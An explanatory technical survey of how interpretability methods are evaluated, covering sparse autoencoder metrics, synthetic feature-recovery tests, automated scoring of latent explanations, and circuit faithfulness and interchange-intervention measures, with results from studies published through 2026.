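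In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, team members called their training loss "a useful proxy" for the quality of an SAE. They generally welcomed any change that consistently lowered it by at least 1%. But they warned that the loss tracked useful features imperfectly and might stop tracking them at larger scales, so people still needed to inspect the latents. They were warier of L0, which could be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

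By June 2024, Anthropic's team had begun to doubt its verdict on tanh. It was testing TopK and Gated SAEs, which also reduce shrinkage, and wanted to know whether their better curves came with the same drawback. Both had more high-frequency latents than the standard design. Team members scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference in how consistent the activating examples were. However, they had left out the examples with the weakest activations, because these looked different enough to reveal which design they came from.

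A TopK SAE with K set to 100 had dozens of latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. But at lower values of K, the team was satisfied that the latents were at least as good as those of standard SAEs. They concluded that the tanh penalty might have been less harmful than they had thought, at least for SAEs with many latents and a low L0.

The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* recommended a way to train SAEs that again used the tanh penalty, this time in a JumpReLU SAE. For dictionary directions of length one, the penalty was $\lambda \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i)$. Any latent with a value above about 0.5 adds nearly the same amount to the penalty, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of active latents. The team evidently thought tanh was worth using again, but this doesn't explain why the latents had been so hard to read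 in 2024.

Later work by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, suggests one possible reason. They studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When they removed these latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, the new SAE had far fewer frequent latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the frequent latents seem to reflect something in the model and not just a flaw in the SAE's training.

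Some of these latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, information the model always needs. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is hard to see a pattern in the text that activates these latents, but switching certain ones off changes the model's uncertainty. Sun and colleagues did not study the tanh SAEs, so their results can't show that those latents were meaningful too.

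The tanh case is still good evidence that L0 and loss recovered can improve together while an SAE becomes harder to understand. It is weaker evidence that the SAE had become worse at finding the network's features, because the team judged the latents by how easily people could interpret them, which is also an imperfect proxy for whether they match something the network uses. The team found a problem by inspection that the metrics had missed, but needed further experiments to find out how serious it was.

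### Three thousand planted features

With artificial data, researchers can measure how many true features an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

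In one setting, every feature was equally common. In the more realistic setting, frequencies ranged from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16, to reflect real text, where a few concepts are common and most are rare. The team tried four designs, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK is like TopK, but it selects the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka is a hierarchical version of BatchTopK.

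| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

In the realistic setting, the three designs that recovered 7 to 9% of the features explained 71% of the variance. With equal frequencies, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Evidently, many different dictionaries can reconstruct such data fairly well. This problem is much harder than the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set, in which BatchTopK SAEs found all 50 features once they had the right L0. Those 50 features were at right angles to one another, whereas 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions must overlap.

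In the realistic setting, an SAE can also miss thousands of rare features with hardly any effect on its explained variance. The range of frequencies the researchers used implies that the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all feature occurrences, while the rarer half make up less than 1%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. By the same calculation, if TopK's 43% were the most common features, they would cover nearly 99% of occurrences. Whether that counts as success depends on whether a researcher needs the rare features.

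TopK recovered nearly all of the many overlapping features when they occurred equally often. The failures of the other three designs on the same kind of data therefore reflect those designs and the way they were trained, rather than a general limit on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues were surprised by how well TopK did, and suggest that its simpler selection rule may be more stable.

Because one design did much better than the rest, we can also ask whether explained variance would have identified it. The team ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. There it measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over all true features.

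| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At an L0 of 20, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery. At an L0 of 100, the only difference is that JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost tied on both measures, swap places. A researcher who used the usual curve to choose among these four would have picked the best one.

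The same researcher could not have told how good that SAE was from its explained variance. TopK at an L0 of 20 and BatchTopK at an L0 of 100 both have an explained variance of about 0.89, but their similarities are 0.644 and 0.489. Even the ranking may not hold more widely, since four designs are a small sample and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a case in which the correct dictionary ranks last.

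Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models. On Gemma 2 2B, a TopK SAE scored about as well on standard metrics with parts of it fixed at random values as it did when fully trained. But they argue that these metrics can't distinguish real features from random directions. If so, similar scores can't show that the fully trained SAE failed to find Gemma's features.

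## Scoring written explanations of features

An SAE's reconstruction error and L0 don't show whether anyone can tell what its latents stand for. The automated interpretability score is meant to measure this more directly. One language model, the explainer, describes each latent, and another, the scorer, predicts the latent's activity from the description.

### How the pipeline works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the method at OpenAI to explain single neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs and made it much cheaper. They worked in four steps:

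1. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active.
2. For each latent, they collected 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it, and marked the active tokens.
3. They gave these passages to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a short explanation. Their prompt includes a model answer: for passages with marks on phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", it gives "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".
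4. They gave the explanation to a scorer, along with some passages that activated the latent and some that did not, and compared the scorer's predictions with the latent's real activity.

The last step has several versions. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, the prediction 0, 0, 5, 0 has a correlation of 1 with them, because only the relative sizes matter. The prediction 0, 5, 0, 0 has a correlation of −0.33, although it is off by only one position. Simulation therefore rewards explanations that identify the exact tokens.

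In detection, the scorer only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage, so an explanation can score well by identifying the right kind of text even if it is wrong about the token. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. This rewards explanations that describe the right kind of token, even if they are vague about the context. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

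The same explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B whose explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages that don't activate the latent also contain such verbs. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognize a marked address but could not tell which part would activate the latent. They recommend using more than one test, and prefer fuzzing and detection to simulation partly because simulating token by token costs about 30 times as much.

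The team also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages of text. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, simulation scores 0.60 and detection scores 0.59. This is decent evidence that the scores measure how well an explanation fits the text, but little evidence about anything else to do with a latent, because the raters judged only the fit.

### Too broad or too narrow

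A score also depends heavily on which passages the scorer sees. Suppose that a latent is active on the word "bank" when it means the edge of a river, and most active in passages about fishing. One explanation is too broad ("the word 'bank'") and another is too narrow ("people fishing from a river bank"). A researcher tests both by detection on ten passages, with a scorer that applies each explanation perfectly:

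| Passage | Latent | Prediction from the broad explanation | Prediction from the narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cast his line from the muddy bank | active | active | active |
| Anglers lined the north bank at dawn | active | active | active |
| The flood washed away part of the bank | active | active | inactive |
| Willows grew along the far bank | active | active | inactive |
| The canoe drifted towards the left bank | active | active | inactive |
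| Preheat the oven to 200 degrees | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| The striker missed a late penalty | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Parliament will vote on the bill tomorrow | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Click here to reset your password | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| She studied the violin in Vienna | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The broad explanation scores ten out of ten, although it is wrong about financial banks. The narrow one scores seven. If the researcher had used only the passages that activate the latent most strongly, all five would have been about fishing, and both explanations would have scored ten. If the five inactive passages had been about interest rates at banks, the broad explanation would have scored five, no better than guessing, and the narrow one would still have scored seven.

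Researchers describe these two kinds of error as low precision and low recall. Precision is the share of predicted activity that is real, and recall is the share of real activity that the explanation predicts. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI warned in a July 2024 blog post that the usual scores are biased towards recall, so broad explanations tend to score too well.

Random sampling rarely exposes such explanations. If one passage in 1,000 mentions a financial bank, the chance that five random passages include one is about 0.5%. The chance rises to about 10% with 100 random inactive passages, the number Paulo and colleagues used in many of their tests. Even then, a single mistake would lower the accuracy on those passages by only one percentage point. The researchers suggest taking harder counterexamples from text that activates similar latents.

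*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness in image networks. It removed correct labels for a concept or added wrong ones, then checked whether each metric's score fell, as it should. On the final layer of one network, the correlation computed on a mix of top-activating and random images fell 95% of the time when labels were removed, but only 49% when they were added. The ordinary correlation fell more than 99% of the time in both tests, so the leniency comes from the choice of images rather than from using a correlation.

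An explanation's score also depends on which passages the explainer is given. One of Paulo and colleagues' latents was active on "buffer", but also on "buff" and on the name of the television character Buffy. An explanation written from only the strongest examples described buffers as things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing. One written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths included the other words and scored 0.95. But for a latent about food, the strongest examples gave the better explanation, which scored 0.89 against 0.57.

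### Retesting OpenAI's neuron explanations

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, but few of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity. In a summary of the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 on simulation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations on new sentences.

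Precision was measured by having GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that an explanation covered, then checking whether the neuron was active on those words. Recall was measured by searching a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, then checking whether the explanation covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

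The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons. But among these 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, however, so the simulation score may still distinguish them from the many explanations that scored poorly.

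Huang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the original test, which used only five top-activating passages and five random ones per neuron. A sample like that makes overly broad explanations hard to catch.

They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behavior as the explanations suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their values with those from the same prompt about the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They ran this test on groups of neurons whose explanations were about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons whose activity closely matched the relevant words had a much larger effect, so better choices existed.

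These figures are for GPT-4's 2023 explanations of neurons. Neurons are often polysemantic, and both explainers and SAEs have improved since, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurate explanations are today. The problem with random counterexamples applies just as much to SAE latents, and possibly more, because latents in larger SAEs tend to be rarer and more specific.

### What a high score leaves open

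These scores measure only how well an explanation predicts a latent's activity, and a latent could be predictable without the network using it. Even if the network does use it, the explanation may not say what for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the next word start with a capital letter or help count sentences, but an explanation of when it is active would be the same in both cases.

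A latent can also have a clear effect and a low score. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It is active wherever such words are likely to come next. This is hard to describe as a pattern in the preceding text, and the latent's detection score was only 0.6. To handle such cases, they devised a test in which the scorer is given text that the model generated with and without boosting the latent. The score is higher if the boosted text makes the explanation more plausible to the scorer. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones.

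A high score also doesn't require an interesting concept. A latent that is active on every "the" is trivial to describe and would get a nearly perfect score. To find such latents, EleutherAI placed words that activated a latent among 19 random tokens and checked whether the latent was still active. In GPT-2's early layers, a substantial share of latents responded to particular words regardless of context. These may well be real features of the network, but an SAE full of them could have a high average score with no latent for an abstract idea. Scores can be high even when the network has learned nothing, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

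### Unstable scores and a rule that ignores the explanation

The average score of a whole SAE is quite repeatable, as Chanin's five runs showed, but scores for individual latents are much less so. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored up to about 270 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They then estimated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean each latent always gets the same score, and a share near 0 would mean the differences are mostly noise.

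Detection scores had reliability values of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models when the explanations were rephrased, but 0.18 and 0.07 when only the random sample of passages changed. Fuzzing scores were unreliable in both cases, with values between 0.16 and 0.35. The ten latents with the highest detection scores on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, which is a problem for anyone who uses the scores to choose which latents to study.

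Pipeline choices also affect comparisons between SAEs. The choice of SAE design never accounted for more than 11% of the variation, less than the pipeline choices combined. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer model and one layer of each network, so the exact shares may differ with other scorers or layers.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different flaw in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. The tests come from 500 random GPT-2 latents. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the latent is most active on the middle token, so that token is usually marked. The middle token is almost never marked in the inactive passages. A rule that ignores the explanation and accepts a passage whenever the middle token is marked has an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read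 the explanations. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.

Chen found no sign that the language models had exploited the middle mark, though very few passages could have revealed this. The models clearly can use explanations. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial model's simulation scores averaged 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. But when a simple rule can score almost perfectly on a test, guessing is the wrong baseline, and Chen recommends reporting the best score such a rule can reach alongside the model's.

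### Rating understandability more directly

Researchers can also ask a person to rate how understandable a latent is, instead of testing predictions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.), one author rated samples of activating text without knowing whether they came from an SAE latent or a neuron. The 14-point scale rewarded a confident, consistent and specific interpretation. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The rater didn't know the source, so a preference for the team's own method is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But these are one person's ratings, and no one could rate millions of latents this way.

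Many researchers now use language models as raters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had two models rate how coherent each latent's top passages were, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two newer models judged whether descriptions of latents were good enough. They agreed on 87% of decisions about descriptions of a latent's effect on the output and 80% of decisions about descriptions of its function. These results show that the ratings are reasonably reliable, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

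Comparisons with people are more informative, and their results vary with the task. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human answers 97.3% of the time when it predicted whether latents would be active on new text. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) had a language model and three psychologists judge whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103.

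The study notes that the model accepted 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, and calls the model an effective aid that still needs human oversight. That assessment seems generous, since the psychologists rejected 64% of what the model accepted. The model and the psychologists agreed on 70% of all candidates, but rejecting every candidate would have produced 81% agreement.

In the August 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team described two tests that tried to do without written explanations. In both, the team's model Claude saw passages that activate a latent. For the contrastive test, the team generated pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. When a latent was active on only one sentence of a pair, Claude had to pick which. The team had noticed that a "flower"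 latent, for example, might respond to a description of one flower but not another, and the test penalizes such gaps. In the sort test, Claude saw examples for two latents and decided which of them a new passage activated.

The team had many candidate metrics and kept those that improved most consistently as the SAE's training loss fell, because earlier experiments had convinced it that a lower loss meant better latents. This was a reasonable way to weed out noisy metrics, but it makes the remaining ones weak evidence that a lower loss means more understandable latents. The team used these metrics to compare newer SAE designs with the standard one and concluded that the newer ones were better. It also no longer found that the tanh penalty made latents unusually hard to read, and its best guess was that other changes to its training method had fixed the problem.

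### Interpretability scores and steering

People who want understandable latents to control a model can check whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for this. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They took each SAE's automated interpretability score from SAEBench and measured how well its latents worked for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instructions and reading fluently. The steering score combines these ratings and is low if any one is low.

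Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. In a random pair of the SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score would also be better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs and unclear among the least sparse. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is an insufficient proxy for steering performance. The score may still be a good measure of understandability, since people might understand a latent well and still find it useless for steering.

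They then looked for the latents that steer best by boosting each one and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its next token. Using only the latents with large changes at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and the percentage by which this selection improved its steering score was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability matters even less for the most useful latents.

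That goes beyond what they measured. An SAE whose steering score improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 100% but still steers better. A correlation with the final steering scores would be a better test, and that correlation could still be positive.

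## Measuring whether a circuit explains a behavior

An automated interpretability score applies to one latent at a time. Circuits involve several parts of a network working together, so they need a different kind of test.

For example, one circuit in GPT-2 identifies Mary as the person to whom John gave a drink. Before the model picks its next token, it computes a number called a logit for every possible token, with higher logits for more probable tokens. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how strongly the model favors the right name. To test the circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check how much of this difference remains.

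Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference with the whole network running ($N$), with only the circuit running ($C$) or with every part disabled ($\varnothing$). A circuit scores 1 if it produces the same difference as the whole network, and 0 if it does no better than the disabled network. It can also score above 1, for instance if the rest of the network normally works against it.

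This fraction is a sufficiency score, because it shows whether the circuit can produce the behavior alone. For a necessity score, researchers do the reverse. They disable the circuit, leave the rest of the network running ($N \setminus C$), and measure how much of the behavior disappears:

$$\frac{m(N) - m(N \setminus C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The two scores can disagree. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. The whole network always gets 1 on both scores, so a circuit also has to be small to be worth reporting.

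### One circuit, two scores

Researchers can disable a part by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many similar sentences (mean ablation), or its output on one other sentence (resample ablation). The choice of method can decide whether a circuit passes.

Suppose a network's logit difference is $m = pg + b$. The circuit computes $p$, which is 3.6 on the sentence about Mary and John because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. A part outside the circuit computes $g$, a signal that the next word should be a name, which is 1 on every sentence of this kind. Other parts contribute $b$, which is 0.4. The whole network therefore has $m = 3.6 \times 1 + 0.4 = 4$ on this sentence.

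The researchers average over sentences that mention three different people, so that no name repeats. On these sentences $p$ and $b$ average 0, but $g$ is still 1.

| Replacement | $g$ | $b$ | $m(C)$ | $m(\varnothing)$ | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Averages | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 90% |

The circuit's necessity score is 90% with either zeros or averages, since both set $p$ to 0 and leave a difference of 0.4. But the part that computes $g$ has a necessity score of 90% with zeros and 0% with averages.

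Both methods are valid. With zeros, recognizing that a name should come next is part of the behavior being tested, and the circuit fails because it can't do that. The averages supply this information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

### Retesting published circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same problem in real circuits. They listed six choices that researchers make when they disable parts of a network, including what to replace the outputs with, at which tokens to replace them, and whether to disable whole parts or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

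"Interpretability in the Wild" reported a faithfulness of 87% for the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. It tested the circuit by disabling whole components, replacing their outputs with averages, although it had defined the circuit as a set of connections between components. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections instead, the score rose substantially, and the version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the replacement outputs came from other sentences instead of averages, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. The original researchers would have had much less confidence in their circuit if they had seen these scores, and might have included different connections.

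Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the whole network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. If a researcher averages the differences first, the circuit recovers $1.75/2.05 \approx 85\%$. If the researcher first computes a percentage for each sentence, the results are 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. The original team averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

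They also found that scores for single sentences varied, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model's behavior on average but not on many individual sentences.

Another circuit they retested recalls which sport an athlete plays. When they replaced the outputs of the rest of the model with outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit got every answer wrong. It did far better when they used average outputs instead. The researchers who proposed the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the low score doesn't refute their claim.

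Knowing the program a network runs does not settle which method of testing a circuit is right. Miller and colleagues studied tiny networks built by compiling a program directly into the weights. One network calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". The calculation depends on each letter's position, and one connection matters only because it carries this information. Replacing the connection's value with zeros destroys the information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, so by that test the circuit can do without the connection.

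An earlier study graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit that includes this connection, although the methods took their replacement values from other inputs. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues then used the circuit without the connection as the correct answer and made all three methods test connections rather than whole parts. Each method recovered this circuit perfectly. The same mismatch can arise when researchers use a human-found circuit as the correct answer.

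### Standardizing the test

These circuits date from 2023, when each team designed its own test. The MIB benchmark standardizes much of the test. It specifies which other inputs supply the replacement values for each test input, so all methods are tested on the same task. It also tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so that nobody can choose only the size that gives the best score.

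Mueller and colleagues noticed, too, that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help a network perform a task, while others wanted every part that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. MIB has a metric for each. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

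A high CPR means a method finds circuits that perform well, and a CMD of 0 means its circuits match the network at every size. If faithfulness is 1.3 over half the range of sizes and 0.7 over the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.3 because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The benchmark includes random circuits as a control. On GPT-2's task with the two names, the random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while the best methods reached 0.02 or 0.03. This is good evidence that CMD can distinguish a circuit that carries the behavior from an arbitrary one.

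A low CMD may not mean that a method has found the right connections. The method with the lowest CMD on that task disables one connection at a time and measures the effect. It did badly on a network in which Mueller and colleagues had planted a known circuit. They scored how well each method ranked true connections above false ones, where chance is 0.5. This method scored 0.28, while the best scored 0.81. They suggest that it may have done worse because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. The two results also come from different networks, so they don't prove that CMD is misleading.

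In a 2025 competition based on MIB, the choice of metric again affected which team did best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team had especially strong CMD scores and another had the strongest CPR scores, with no clear winner overall.

Fixed inputs make scores comparable, but they don't remove the dependence that Miller and colleagues found. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement input largely defines the task. For example, if that input has a random name in place of one of the originals, the circuit has to favor the right name over a random one, which is not quite the same as identifying who received the drink.

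### Swapping internal states

A faithful circuit shows where a behavior happens, but not how. A researcher may believe that a model adds 17 and 25 as children do, by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 and adding the tens. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a way to test this kind of claim. With MIB's example of addition, it works like this:

1. Write down the proposed algorithm and choose one of its intermediate values, here the carried digit.
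2. Choose the part of the network's activations that supposedly stores this value.
3. Run the network on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and save that part of the activations.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, where a 1 carries, but swap in the saved activations.
5. Check the output. The algorithm without its carried 1 gives 32 instead of 42, so the network should also answer 32.

The accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The test is demanding because the network has to make the specific mistake the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues found little sign of a carried digit. The best accuracy at any layer was 44% in Gemma 2 2B, which they consider no better than chance, and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B.

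The second step is the difficult one because a network may spread a value over many neurons. Researchers usually look for the value by training an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. They swap only the coordinates assigned to the value and then convert the vector back. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, trained so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. High accuracy could therefore reflect either the network's own computation or something the map learned in training.

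### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task, there is a map that gives perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

The theorem has five assumptions, most of them mild:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
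- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to any given output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof relies on something like extreme overfitting. Roughly, if a layer's activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can itself compute the algorithm's answer from them, whatever the network was doing, and then output activations that make the network give that answer.

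A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find one, so Sutter and colleagues tried training maps for Pythia language models of four sizes. The models' task was again to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the second half of the sentence repeats the first name or the second. With a non-linear map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem.

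On a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map the researchers tried. They attribute this to a map that was too small. More importantly, a map for the language task failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. A researcher who tests only on new sentences with familiar names would miss this failure, so holding out whole names from training is a much better check.

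Restricting the map to be linear gave more sensible results. Accuracy was low on the untrained 410-million-parameter model and approached 100% only in the fully trained one, roughly following the model's own ability. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task too.

The case for linear maps depends on how networks store information, which researchers are still trying to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing an algorithm's intermediate value non-linearly. The circles in which some models store weekdays and months are consistent with this, because a circle lies in a flat plane, which a linear map can isolate. However, small recurrent networks do store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, and a linear map would miss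 this kind of storage in a large model.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can miss real structure if they allow only linear maps, but with more flexible maps they can find structure that isn't there, and they have no principle for deciding how much flexibility to allow.

In the 2025 competition, one team added non-linear steps to distributed alignment search and beat the standard version. The average score for finding where Llama 3.1 8B stores a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues reported the gain as significant, but warned that non-linear maps can find features that aren't in the model and called for more controls. A simpler non-linear map did equally well, so the gain did not require the most flexible one.

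### Many explanations with perfect scores

False matches can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of many ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

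The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

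They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that might implement each one. This gave 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Even with very few neurons and no trained flexible map, the test couldn't determine which algorithm the network used.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

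These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, though only up to four gates. Many of the circuits presumably overlap heavily, and a researcher might not care which of two nearly identical ones is right. But nobody can list every circuit in a large model to check how many would pass, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

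They also consider whether it matters that more than one circuit can explain a behavior. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists don't need to choose between them. If a circuit is good enough for predicting or changing what a network does, perhaps it doesn't need to be the only one. This answer is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't support a claim to have found the algorithm that the model uses.

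### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if only one value is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Lin and Liu apply this idea to interpretability in *Position* (May 2026). They want researchers who make causal claims to list the assumptions those claims need, test at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. Economists have long followed a similar convention.

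For a circuit, one such assumption is that replacing activations doesn't open a normally dormant route through the network. A high faithfulness score can't confirm this, because opening such a route would also raise the score. For interchange-intervention accuracy, a central assumption is that training the map found a real correspondence. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on untrained models, so high accuracy can't confirm this either.

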